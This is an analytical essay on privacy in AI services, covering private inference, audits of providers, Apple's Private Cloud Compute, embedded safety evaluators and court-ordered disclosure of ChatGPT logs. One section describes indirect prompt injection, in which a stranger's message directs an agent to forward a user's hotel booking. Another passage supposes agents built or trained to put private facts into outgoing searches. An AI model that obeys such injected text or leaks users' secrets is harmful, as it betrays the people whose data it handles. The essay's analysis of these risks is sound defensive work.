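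Suppose a prompt asks how to tell Bob about an oncologist's appointment on Tuesday. "Bob" has a privacy score of 0.9, "oncologist" 0.4 and "Tuesday" 0.1. The link between "Bob" and "oncologist" has a context score of 0.2, and the link between "oncologist" and "Tuesday" has a score of 0.5. If privacy and context count equally, hiding "Bob" gains 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Hiding "oncologist" as well would break only the link to "Tuesday", which gives 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the software leaves that word in. The provider doesn't learn Bob's name but can still tell that the prompt concerns cancer.

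Gu and colleagues assume that the provider sees only the edited prompt, the model's response and the public editing procedure. They test whether it can recover the hidden words or infer sensitive facts from the rest, but exclude attacks that use records about the particular user. In Paverd and colleagues' terms, this leaves Init almost empty. A real provider may have the user's name, payment details and earlier conversations, one of which might mention Bob. It could use these records without deviating from the protocol, so the provider Gu and colleagues assume is weaker than an ordinary honest-but-curious one.

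*SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between a trusted execution environment and a GPU, much as Talaria does. Its trusted environment also holds the weights, so it can calculate the effect of any mask in advance. It adds independent random noise to every number, which avoids Talaria's problem with the public base. The paper's attack reconstructed prompts with almost 80% accuracy without the noise, but did little better with it than guessing words that unrelated prompts have in common. The formal guarantee weakens with the square root of the prompt's length, so it is ten times weaker for 100 tokens than for one.

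They call an honest-but-curious GPU "a realistic assumption" because providers usually care about their reputation. This has a practical consequence for their design. Slalom, a 2019 system by Tramèr and Boneh on which they build, checks the GPU's work with a method called Freivalds' algorithm. In the earlier example, the trusted environment could choose a secret pair, (3, 2), and multiply W by it in advance to get (7, 2). When it sends the GPU (6, 13) and receives (6, 25), it calculates two totals:

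6 × 7 + 13 × 2 = 68

6 × 3 + 25 × 2 = 68

If the GPU had returned (6, 24), the second total would have been 66, and the trusted environment would have detected the error. The check takes much less computation than repeating the multiplication.

Batan Arachchige and colleagues leave out Slalom's check on the GPU's results because they assume that the GPU computes correctly. Slalom has to convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, partly to make the check possible, which reduces accuracy. Their system avoids the conversion and is up to 43% faster. But the design relies on the provider being afraid to damage its reputation by cheating, and leaving out the check removes a way to catch it.

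### What a user could detect

Most people use AI services with none of these protections. They see only the answers, so they can detect cheating only if it changes those answers.

**Model substitution.** A provider can save money by secretly answering with a cheaper model than the one it advertises. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers several ways to hide the substitution. The provider can use a compressed version of the advertised model, which gives similar answers, or switch between the two models at random. It can also recognize test questions and answer them with the advertised model, or limit the information it returns with each answer.

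An audit needs many more questions if the provider mixes models. Suppose a test question exposes the cheaper model 20% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the provider always uses that model, ten questions have an 89% chance of detecting it. If the provider uses it for a tenth of requests, the auditor needs about 100 questions for nearly the same chance. Most differences between models are statistical, and detecting a statistical signal one-tenth as strong takes roughly 100 times as many answers.

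*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) makes tests harder for a provider to recognize by using natural questions and sending each one only once. In a rank test, the auditor also runs a trusted copy of the model. If the copy answers a question 99 times, for example, the auditor can rank all 100 answers by score and note the position of the provider's answer. If the provider is running the same model, every position is equally likely. Over many questions, a different model's answers tend to cluster in some positions. The paper tries the test on compressed, retrained and entirely different models, as well as on three public services.

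The auditor needs a trusted copy, which outsiders can obtain only if the model's weights are available. *KBF* (2026) addresses a case where they are not. Some companies resell access to other companies' models, and earlier studies reported resellers that misrepresented which model they offered. The auditor collects questions near the limit of the advertised model's knowledge, which that model answers consistently but a cheaper model often answers differently. The auditor then compares the reseller's answers with those from the model's official service.

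This method can expose a dishonest reseller, but it assumes the official provider is honest. If OpenAI or Anthropic secretly served a cheaper model to everyone, the auditor's reference answers would come from that model too. An auditor with older answers might notice the change, but could not easily show that the provider had broken a promise. An audit from another account also would not reveal a substitution that affected only one customer.

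**Altered answers.** A provider could also keep the advertised model but add hidden instructions, for example to favor a partner's products. If an auditor had a trusted copy of the model, a rank test might reveal a persistent change. A change that affected only one user's questions on one subject would be much harder to detect. Models often give different answers to the same question, so a single odd answer is weak evidence of tampering. If the provider's terms let it change its instructions at any time, the change isn't a deviation.

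A provider can secretly keep a copy of a prompt without changing the answer, so no test of the answers can detect it. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *Ask in the Crowd* that users can't see what happens inside AI services and that providers may store what they receive. They propose hiding the real question among invented ones, so that the provider can't tell which is real even if it logs them all.

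The deviation that outsiders can best detect is therefore a commercial fraud that need not expose anyone's data. Even if a provider passed an audit of its models, the audit would not show how it handles its logs.

### Contracts and outside assessors

A contract that prohibits secret logging satisfies the first of the five conditions, because it specifies what the provider may do, and damages for breach increase *L*. But the customer is no more likely to discover a breach unless the contract also lets someone inspect the provider's systems. A bank may be able to negotiate that right, while someone with a free account normally has to accept the standard terms.

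Since late 2026, two leading AI companies have let outsiders examine some of their work from the inside. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the six-member team has company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic compares the team to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside the largest banks.

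This is much better access than anyone could get by testing answers, but Anthropic describes its purpose as assessing the company's models and safety practices. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier written that embedded evaluators should check whether companies keep their safety commitments, report incidents and help assess whether models behave as intended. An evaluator might come across misuse of customers' data while doing this, but looking for it is not the stated task. The terms that Сизов quotes list customer data among the categories that Anthropic can require METR to redact. That is sensible, since a public report shouldn't contain people's conversations, but it doesn't give METR the job of checking how Anthropic handles them.

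OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, lists Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors who will evaluate "model alignment, safeguards, and monitoring systems". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal tests for behavior such as deception and manipulation. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Both projects examine how the models behave, so a good result from either would not be evidence that OpenAI deletes the prompts it promises to delete.

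Researchers have also criticized the access itself. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many consider OpenAI's program far more restrictive than the "employee level" access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. SE Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. It also quotes METR's acknowledgment that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. These are fair objections to treating METR as a regulator, but weaker objections to using it as a source of evidence, because outsiders would probably notice if Anthropic ended the access after an unwelcome report.

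Outsiders may still be unable to check what an assessor found. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say so, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, accepted in a letter to a House of Commons committee that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the details could help other AI developers.

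An audit of how a company handles user data might need fewer redactions of that kind. An assessor could read the logging code, compare it with the software on the company's servers, and check which employees had opened which conversations. The assessor could then report whether the company had kept its promises, without publishing any conversations or revealing how the models work. This could uncover secret logging that no test of the models' answers would find.

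## Apple's Siri on Google's models: private inference and agents that act

An ordinary AI provider can promise not to store users' prompts, but outsiders can't check whether it keeps that promise. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) describes a cloud service meant to solve this problem. An iPhone or Mac runs small AI models itself and sends harder requests to Private Cloud Compute (PCC). In June 2026, Apple extended PCC to Google's data centers to support a new version of its assistant, Siri, which can search a user's messages and act in apps. The new Siri came out with iOS 27 that September, after a two-year delay (Viticci, *iOS and iPadOS 27*, 2026).

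### How a request reaches the server

Homomorphic encryption would be the most direct way to keep Apple from reading prompts. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security firm's assessment, explains that it can't yet handle large language models at this scale, so Apple's servers need the unencrypted text. PCC therefore relies on trusted hardware and on restricting what the servers' software can do:

1. The phone asks for servers, and a load balancer (a machine that spreads the work) offers it a small group of them.
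2. Each server attests to the software it is running. The phone looks for that software's fingerprint in a public log and rejects any server whose software isn't there.
3. The phone encrypts the prompt so that only the servers in the group can read it. The load balancer and other machines along the way don't have the key.
4. A server decrypts the prompt, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

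Apple left out general-purpose logging and the tools administrators normally use to log in to a server remotely. Only a fixed set of operational measurements can leave the machine. The server also encrypts its storage with keys that it replaces at every restart and never saves, so a restart makes any leftover data unreadable.

Apple also tries to protect individual targets. In the earlier examples, fear of discovery did little to protect a single journalist. PCC uses a relay and single-use credentials to hide who sent a request, much as Live Caller ID Lookup does, so the load balancer can't steer the journalist's requests to a compromised server.

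Suppose there are 1,000 servers and each phone encrypts its request for ten of them, chosen at random. An attacker who controls one server can decrypt at most 1% of requests and can't choose whose. The attacker would need to control about 67 servers to have an even chance of being able to decrypt a particular request. Apple wants targeting one user to require "a wide attack that's likely to be detected". In the covert model, this raises ε for attacks on a single user, where it is usually lowest.

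### What outsiders can check

Apple promises to publish the software image of every production release within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if an update replaces it. The phone can check immediately that a server's software is in the log, but researchers may have to wait to examine it. A release that secretly copied prompts could therefore run for up to 90 days before outsiders had a chance to find the code.

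Apple could not remove that release from the log without someone noticing, though, and anyone could examine the published image as evidence. Such evidence is much stronger than a suspicion that a chatbot company keeps its customers' prompts, and it gives Apple the kind of incentive that Aumann and Lindell had in mind.

But Apple risks exposure only if somebody examines the software. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let anyone with a suitable Mac run the server software in a virtual machine and modify it. Apple has also released source code for some components, including the software on the phone that checks the attestations. It offers up to $1 million for a remote attack that takes over a server, and up to $250,000 for accessing a user's request data outside the protected servers. The rewards give researchers a reason to run checks that few users would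 attempt.

*Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* (Sullivan, 2026) quotes the privacy researcher Florian Schaub, who says that consumers often can't inspect code themselves but Apple's openness helps outsiders validate its claims. Apple also pays for a conventional audit. The most recent one, EY's *Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026), covers the year to April 30, 2026, which ended before the move to Google's data centers.

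Attestation reduces what users have to take on trust but doesn't eliminate it. In the original design, Apple makes the server software, the chip that attests to it, and the phone that checks the attestation. Researchers can read the software, but they can't confirm that the data center chips are built as Apple describes. Apple photographs the components in high resolution before sealing each server, and an outside observer monitors the checks when the server arrives. These steps make it harder for a supplier or an intruder to tamper with the servers. They offer less protection against Apple itself, although employees might reveal a secret change.

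### The move to Google's data centers

In June 2026, Apple announced five models built with Google. Two run on the user's device and three run on PCC. The most capable, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, runs on NVIDIA processors in Google's data centers, while the other two server models run on Apple's chips. Apple uses AFM 3 Cloud Pro for complex reasoning and for tasks in which the model operates other software, so the requests in which Siri acts most like an agent are processed in Google's data centers.

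Apple can build a model with Google's technology without giving Google the prompts. According to MacTechNews' *Federighi und Co. über die enge Google-Kooperation*, Apple executives told reporters that Siri uses neither Google Search nor the systems where Google runs models for its own customers.

InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) lists three layers of trusted hardware: NVIDIA's protection for graphics processors, Intel's for virtual machines, and a Google security chip called Titan. In *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (2026), Patil and Lagar-Cavilla of Google say that Apple and Google built the platform together. Apple still controls the software, and its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that Apple devices will trust only software that Apple has approved.

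This arrangement usefully divides power between the two companies. Apple writes the software and Google has the machines, which phones should refuse to use if Google changes the software. Google could still try to break the hardware's protections, and Apple could sign a dishonest release, but neither has the complete control that Apple has over its own data centers. Attestation also no longer depends on a single manufacturer.

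Companies can already rent confidential virtual machines, but Apple says it doesn't rely on them alone. It assumes the software underneath the virtual machine, down to the firmware, could expose data, and promises to open that software to inspection too.

Not all of this was in place in June. Apple said it would phase in the full protections over the summer and release an updated security guide and details of the research program later in the year. Sullivan wrote at the time that users largely had to take Apple's word for how their data was routed until the company opened the new arrangement to inspection.

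### Physical attacks on trusted hardware

In 2025, several academic teams attached inexpensive devices to the memory of servers with Intel or AMD processors. They observed or altered the encrypted data as it moved between memory and processor, and in some cases extracted the keys that sign attestations. Someone with such a key can make an unprotected machine look like a protected one, and users' devices would then send it their data. Intel and AMD replied that these protections were not designed to stop attacks requiring physical access.

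That limit is reasonable for a company worried about remote hackers. It is less reassuring to users who want protection from the data center's operator, which always has physical access. If the hardware can't stop the operator, users are again relying on the operator's reputation, and outsiders would find little evidence if someone attached a device to a server in a locked building.

Apple's extension includes two measures that would make such an attack harder. A permanent public ledger lists every Google machine in the service, which should make it difficult to add an unlisted one. Attestation for components that could leak user data must also rely on hardware from at least two independent vendors, so one stolen key should not be enough. But if Google's Titan chip is one of the two, Google would have to defeat only the other vendor's hardware. The measures that keep an attacker from targeting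 a particular user also apply here, because Apple's original threat model included sophisticated attackers who might extract data from a server.

### Services that only return an answer

Meta's WhatsApp introduced a similar service, Private Processing, in 2025. It can, for example, summarize unread messages. It too runs AI models in trusted hardware and uses a relay to hide who is asking. The task ends when the summary reaches the user's phone. If the hardware and software work as described, Meta learns almost nothing about the messages' contents.

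Private inference suits a task like this because only the user needs the result. The new Siri can do such tasks too, but Apple also wants it to run errands that involve other people and services.

### An agent that plans a dinner

One objection to the new Siri, from June 2026, accepts that private inference probably works against the company running the model. The problem is what the agent does next. Suppose Alice asks an agent to arrange dinner for six friends on Friday:

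1. The agent searches her messages to find out who is free and what they eat. It learns that Bob is allergic to peanuts and that Carol is pregnant, which Carol has told only Alice.
2. On a protected server, the model works out that the restaurant must be able to avoid peanuts and offer dishes that are safe during pregnancy.
3. The model doesn't know which restaurants have a free table, so the agent asks a search engine or a more capable AI model run by another company.
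4. The agent books a table and writes to the guests.

Private inference protects the second step, but in the third the agent has to send a query that the search service can read. It could ask for restaurants with a table for six, or send everything it has learned about the guests and ask for the best choice. The longer query would probably get a better answer with less work, so an engineer might choose it without meaning to invade anyone's privacy. The search service would then learn that one guest is pregnant, even though the encryption and trusted hardware worked perfectly.

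The most important adversary here may therefore be whoever designed the model and wrote its instructions. An advertising company that can't read its users' messages could give them an agent that reads the messages for them, and instruct it to include "all relevant context" in its searches. The company would then receive those searches through its own search engine. They might be more valuable than the messages, because the agent would already have worked out what each user wanted to buy.

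Attestation would not prevent this, because it would only confirm that the server was running the approved software, including the instruction to share generously. Researchers might find the instruction if it were written in the published files. They would have much more trouble if the model had learned to do this in training, since nobody can identify such behavior by reading billions of numerical weights. The virtual machine that Apple released in 2024 runs demonstration models, so it is better suited to finding a hidden logging routine than to learning how the production model writes its searches.

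Private inference would not stop an agent from leaking if the company had designed it to, but none of this is evidence that Apple or any other company has done so.

### When no query counts as a deviation

The honest-but-curious assumption is meaningful only if people can tell what counts as a deviation. In private information retrieval they can, because the protocol specifies every message. When the device in the SimplePIR example sent (321, 793), anyone who knew its secret number and errors could repeat the calculation and confirm that the query was correct. Sending the record number in readable form instead would clearly have been a violation.

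An agent's protocol amounts to an instruction to be helpful. For Alice's dinner, it might send any of these searches:

- restaurants downtown with a table for six on Friday
- restaurants downtown with a table for six on Friday and a peanut-free kitchen
- restaurants downtown for six on Friday, one guest allergic to peanuts and one pregnant

Each is a sensible way to carry out the request. The third reveals Carol's secret, but it also helps to avoid a restaurant that serves mostly raw fish. An auditor who could read every search still couldn't tell which of them broke the rules. Hardly anything the agent sends could count as a deviation, so a company that runs such an agent meets the honest-but-curious assumption almost automatically, and the assumption gives Carol no protection.

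Simulation proofs have the same difficulty, because someone has to specify what the search service may learn. If it may learn "whatever the model decides to send", the proof always works, since the simulator gets the query as part of its input and only has to copy it, even if the query mentions Carol.

A stricter protocol would make it possible to identify deviations again. Suppose a company announced that restaurant searches could contain only a place, a time and a number of guests. Software on the phone could then block a query about peanuts, and researchers could check that it did. But the agent would then have to fetch the menus of perhaps 60 restaurants and compare them on the protected server. At 2,000 tokens per menu, it would read 120,000 tokens instead of a few thousand.

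Such a rule is harder to write for an agent that accepts any request. A search for a doctor has to mention a medical problem, and a search for a lawyer may have to mention a crime. A general rule that the agent may share only what is "necessary" would leave the decision to the model again. The placeholders that Gu and colleagues use to hide private details wouldn't help much, because a search engine can't find a kitchen that avoids an ingredient if the search doesn't name it.

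Outsiders could still measure how much an agent reveals. A tester could put an invented secret in a phone's messages, request a series of errands and look for the secret in the agent's searches. If it turned up in 1% of errands, 300 errands would give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Publishing the result might embarrass the company even if it had broken no promise, so concern for its reputation could have some effect on its behavior. But the company could answer that the agent was only being helpful, and customers would have to decide whether they agreed.

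### Instructions from strangers

An agent can also leak data when its designer has done nothing wrong. A language model receives the user's request and the text of an email as one stream of words, so it may treat a sentence in the email as a command. Attackers exploit this through indirect prompt injection. A stranger could send Alice a message that tells her agent to find her hotel booking and forward it, and the agent might comply even if Alice never reads the message.

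Sullivan cites the programmer Simon Willison, who uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out. A phone assistant that reads email and writes messages has all three. Natalie Shapira, a security researcher at Northeastern University, told Sullivan that autonomous agents create many more openings for such attacks.

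The honest-but-curious assumption does not cover this case, because it describes the server's behavior and the attacker here is a third party. Apple could follow its protocol exactly and make no attempt to learn about Alice, and the agent could still send her booking to a thief. Apple does have a reason to prevent such attacks, since victims would probably complain and damage its reputation. But it may not be able to, because models still can't reliably distinguish a user's instructions from a stranger's.

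### Where Siri's searches go

One reply to the objection about outgoing searches is that Siri works differently from the agent in the dinner example. According to this reply, software on the user's device coordinates each request, the models cannot access the open internet, and facts about the world come from an index Apple builds in advance from web pages. Apple's documents support parts of this.

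In its June press release, Apple (2026) describes a "system orchestrator" that uses an index of the user's content and a set of tools for acting in apps, both entirely on the device. But the cloud also takes part in the coordination. Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, dated October 26, 2026, states that PCC analyzes a request to decide whether to answer it on the device, from the web or with information from the user's apps. PCC is supposed to delete the request afterwards, so this is not in itself a leak.

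The claim about internet access is plausible. According to Apple's terms, web lookups go through its own Search service, which is consistent with the models having no internet connection of their own. If so, Siri isn't sending Alice's secrets to arbitrary websites. Users can also choose to send an image to Google or turn on a ChatGPT extension, and then Google's or OpenAI's policies apply.

Apple's *Search & Privacy*, also dated October 26, states that when Siri needs information from the web, "your request or a subset of it" may still go to Apple, which may store it. Apple stores search queries by default and can use them to tune its search models. Users can turn off this storage, but Apple continues to store searches they make through Siri if they have also joined a program to help improve it.

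Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, made a different promise in June. Bloomberg's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* quotes his assurance that users' requests are "never stored" and "never accessible to anyone". MacTechNews reports this as a promise about PCC, and it matches Apple's documents on PCC. It doesn't hold for the part of a request that goes on to Search, though a user who heard only the promise could easily assume that it did.

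Apple does limit what it can do with the searches. It files them under a random identifier that changes several times an hour and isn't linked to the user's account, and it says it doesn't sell data about Siri requests or use it to build marketing profiles. But an agent might make every search for Alice's dinner within a minute, presumably under the same identifier. Together, the searches could describe the group quite well, and any names in them would still be readable.

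The main question is whether a search can contain something the model found in a private message. Apple's terms exclude search results that show files or other content on the device, but they don't exclude facts that the model might put into the query. "A subset" of the request could mean anything from two words to nearly all of it. Apple's security guide may define the channel more closely. Its table of contents, as listed by the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas, includes an appendix on a "Tool Gateway Protocol" that covers message formats and connections. But even a precise message format could allow the model to include Carol's secret in the search terms.

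Some errands don't require this kind of sharing. In Apple's June demonstration, which Sullivan describes, Siri looked up the World Cup schedule on the internet and found a mention of coconut cookies in the user's messages, then used both in an invitation. The search for the schedule didn't need to mention the cookies. Alice's dinner is harder because the private facts determine which restaurants are suitable.

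Apple's private lookups can't easily replace web searches. They work for fixed databases, such as the ready-made images that Apple mentions in its terms of September 14, 2026. Searching the web for the best answer to a free-form question takes far more computation, which is probably why Apple's servers still read those queries.

Users can also export an Apple Intelligence Report, which lists the requests that their device sent to PCC and to extensions such as ChatGPT. Apple doesn't list ordinary web searches among the report's contents. If Alice used the report to check whether Siri had shared information about Carol, she would find the PCC request, which Apple couldn't read, but she might not find the web search, which Apple could read.

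## Court orders: Google's location history and ChatGPT's logs

Apple's Search service stores users' queries by default, and a court can order a company to hand over almost anything it stores. The reputation argument doesn't apply to court orders, because the last of the five conditions is that the server is free to refuse.

A server can obey a disclosure order without deviating from its protocol. The honest-but-curious model lets the server keep every message it receives, and the order gives someone else a copy of the server's view. Cryptography still helps, because if the server can't learn anything from its view, neither can a court. If police demanded the log of Narayanan and colleagues' friend-finder, they would get the numbers 57, 94 and 6 from the earlier example, which fit every pair of cells equally well.

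A court can also combine information that the designers meant to keep separate. The friend-finder fails if the server colludes with Alice. Police could get the same result months later with warrants for the server's log and Alice's phone, if the phone still held the keys. A court could also obtain and compare the queries sent to the two servers in Chor and colleagues' retrieval scheme, even if the servers had never communicated. Neither method works once the servers have deleted the messages.

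### How Google answered geofence warrants

A geofence warrant requires a company to identify the phones that were in a given place at a given time, whereas an ordinary warrant for location data names a suspect. Google could comply because its Location History service recorded the position of each participating user's phone about every two minutes.

The official summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) describes one such warrant. In May 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Witnesses and security footage showed that he had come from the corner of a neighboring church and seemed to be talking on a phone, but the police could not find out who he was. In June, a magistrate approved a warrant for phones within 150 meters of the credit union. It set out three steps:

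1. Google gives the police the locations of all phones inside the circle from 30 minutes before the robbery to 30 minutes after it, without names.
2. The police shorten the list. For the phones still on it, Google supplies locations over two hours, including places outside the circle.
3. The police shorten the list again, and Google provides the names and phone numbers of the remaining users.

Google eventually named three people. One of them, Okello Chatrie, had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed toward a residential area immediately after it.

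With a location reading every two minutes, a phone leaves about 60 points in two hours. Removing the user's name from this trail gives limited protection, because the trail may lead to the user's home. Paverd and colleagues found a similar weakness in the electricity meter that sent its readings under a pseudonym. The first list could also include anyone who happened to be at the church.

There is still a good case for this warrant. The police were investigating a serious crime, had run out of other leads and had a magistrate's approval. Law Officer's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) points out that the warrant led them to the robber. The three steps also limited how many people's names the police received. If Google had held no location records, the people at the church would have kept their privacy, but the police would also have had no location data on the robber.

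### The Supreme Court's ruling

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches. Chatrie argued that the police had searched his data under an invalid warrant, and asked the trial court to exclude the evidence. The court agreed that the warrant violated the amendment but admitted the evidence because the police had acted in good faith. An appeals panel then held that the police had not conducted a search, because Chatrie had voluntarily exposed two hours of data to Google. The full appeals court split evenly on whether there had been a search.

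On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the police had conducted a search. The government had relied on the third-party doctrine, under which people can lose constitutional protection for information they voluntarily give a company. If that doctrine applied to everything on a company's servers, the police could read it all without a warrant. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that phone users don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that Chatrie had no expectation of privacy in this data.

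The Court had already ruled in 2018 that police conduct a search when they obtain a phone company's records of which cell towers a phone used. The majority found Location History even more revealing. It locates a phone to within about 20 meters, about 720 times a day. Tower records place a phone within an area of at least an eighth of a square mile, 101 times a day. The majority also compared Location History to emails, photographs and calendars, which people regard as their own even when Google stores them. That reasoning could well extend to chatbot conversations, but the Court ruled only on location data.

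The ruling doesn't ban geofence warrants. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the majority left lower courts to decide whether this warrant was specific enough and based on sufficient grounds for suspicion. Law Officer, a publication for police, argues that they should welcome the decision. A warrant requirement protects users against casual snooping, but the police in Midlothian had a warrant, and Google complied with it.

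### Google gives up the data

Google had changed its service before the Court ruled. The privacy site I Am Not The Product reports that Google moved the storage of location data to users' devices in 2023 and stopped answering geofence warrants in 2025. Versus Texas' legal guide *Chatrie v United States* gives the same period for the changes to Location History.

The move works against geofence warrants because finding out who was near the credit union takes a database that covers everyone. When each phone holds only its own history, the police would have to search every phone to get the same answer. They can still seek a warrant for the phone of someone they already suspect.

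Google could not have ignored the 2019 warrant to protect its reputation, but concern for its reputation could give it a reason to redesign the service before the next warrant arrived. Such a redesign hurts investigators, who may have no substitute for the location data when they have a crime scene but no suspect.

I Am Not The Product lists Microsoft, Yahoo, Uber and Snap among the companies that still store location data on their servers. A ride-hailing company that used ORide would have much less to disclose, because it would hold pick-up zones and fare reports but no exact locations.

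### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying millions of its articles to build ChatGPT (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). Other news organizations brought similar cases. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how often it reproduced their articles for users.

OpenAI normally erases a deleted chat within 30 days. According to Ars Technica's *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*, the news organizations argued that this was destroying evidence, because people who had used ChatGPT to get around a paywall were especially likely to delete the chat. If 100 chats in a million reproduced an article, and users deleted 60% of those but only 10% of the rest, about 1 in 22,500 of the surviving chats would reproduce an article, compared with 1 in 10,000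 before the deletions. An expert who studied only the surviving chats would underestimate the rate of copying by more than half.

Magistrate Judge Ona Wang at first refused to order OpenAI to keep everything. In January 2025 she asked whether it could set aside or anonymize the chats that users had deleted. In its later replies, OpenAI didn't say whether it would do this without an order. On May 13, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, directed the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied even if the user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), the order was meant to help establish whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence.

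In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), OpenAI told users that the order affected its Free, Plus, Pro and Team subscriptions, as well as most developers who use its models through its programming interface. It didn't affect Enterprise and Edu customers, or business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, whose prompts OpenAI never stores. OpenAI called the demand an overreach that conflicted with its privacy commitments, and appealed. It put the chats in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open.

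District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order. Ars Technica reports that Stein pointed to OpenAI's user agreement, which allows the company to keep data for legal proceedings. OpenAI's published deletion policy has the same exception, "unless we are legally required to retain them," so the company did not break its own rules by keeping chats that users had deleted. With such an exception, a court can change what the server does while the provider still follows its protocol.

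Deleted chats still disappeared from users' accounts, so users couldn't tell from the app that OpenAI was keeping them. They could find out only because the court order was public and OpenAI objected to it publicly.

OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement recorded in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving the logs of accounts connected with dozens of websites the news organizations had named.

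The order greatly increased what OpenAI held about some people. Under its ordinary policy, OpenAI holds at most about 300 chats at any time from someone who has ten a day and deletes them immediately. The order lasted 136 days and also covered chats already waiting for deletion when it began, so OpenAI could have ended up with about 1,660 from that person. OpenAI says the stored data dates from April to September 2025, which fits this calculation.

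### Twenty million conversations

Keeping the chats did not give the news organizations access to them. The news organizations sought a separate sample of older conversations. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the Times first demanded 1.4 billion. The news organizations later asked for 120 million and then accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI expected to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations, but the news organizations wanted all 20 million. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all of them after removing identifying details.

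In a letter to Wang, OpenAI (2025) objected that removing names and other identifiers would leave a lot of private information, such as medical details, source code and trading strategies. The objection is serious. If Alice had asked ChatGPT to plan her dinner, the edited log might still describe a party of six with one guest who is allergic to peanuts and another who is secretly pregnant. A reader who knew the group could recognize them.

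OpenAI also argued that nearly all the conversations were irrelevant. The news organizations' own expert had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% would contain relevant output, which is 200 to 1,200 conversations out of 20 million. OpenAI wrote that no court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages. It added that the Times had resisted producing 82,150 of its own ChatGPT logs on similar grounds.

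The News Plaintiffs (2025), as the news organizations call themselves in court, replied that privacy was a pretext. OpenAI was already removing identifying details, and a protective order limited access to a small group bound by confidentiality. The plaintiffs denied conceding that nearly all the logs were irrelevant. They pointed out that Anthropic was producing five million chats in a copyright case brought by music publishers, a case OpenAI's own lawyer had described to Wang as the most relevant precedent.

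The expert's low estimate helps explain why the sample had to be large. Among 20,000 conversations, at most about one would be expected to be relevant, which is too few to measure anything. An expert also needs the total number of conversations to calculate how often copying occurs, but OpenAI could have reported that number without handing over the text of the irrelevant ones. The better argument for full disclosure is that OpenAI proposed to find the relevant chats partly by matching runs of words, which could miss a close paraphrase, and the news organizations would have had to trust their opponent's search.

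Stein affirmed the production order on January 5, 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes the finding that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the documents. The National Law Review lists the safeguards she relied on: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and the protective order. OpenAI says it has complied and that its controls prevent the Times from copying or printing material not directly relevant to the case.

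The Supreme Court's ruling for Chatrie would not have helped these users, because the Fourth Amendment restrains the government and the Times is a private company using the ordinary rules for gathering evidence in a lawsuit. Those rules require the material to be relevant and the burden to be proportionate, but they don't require any suspicion of the people whose chats the other side receives.

### The dispute over what OpenAI kept

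OpenAI delivered its first version of the 20 million conversations in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per conversation. Wang called it unusable, and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January. In March 2026 she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it added a filter against reproducing copyrighted books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

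In July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI. They say OpenAI kept deleting chats after the May 2025 order, so it had to replace more than a million conversations in the sample. They also accuse OpenAI of falsely telling the court that it could not search its logs for their articles. Their evidence includes sworn testimony from an OpenAI employee whom Wang had ordered to testify a second time.

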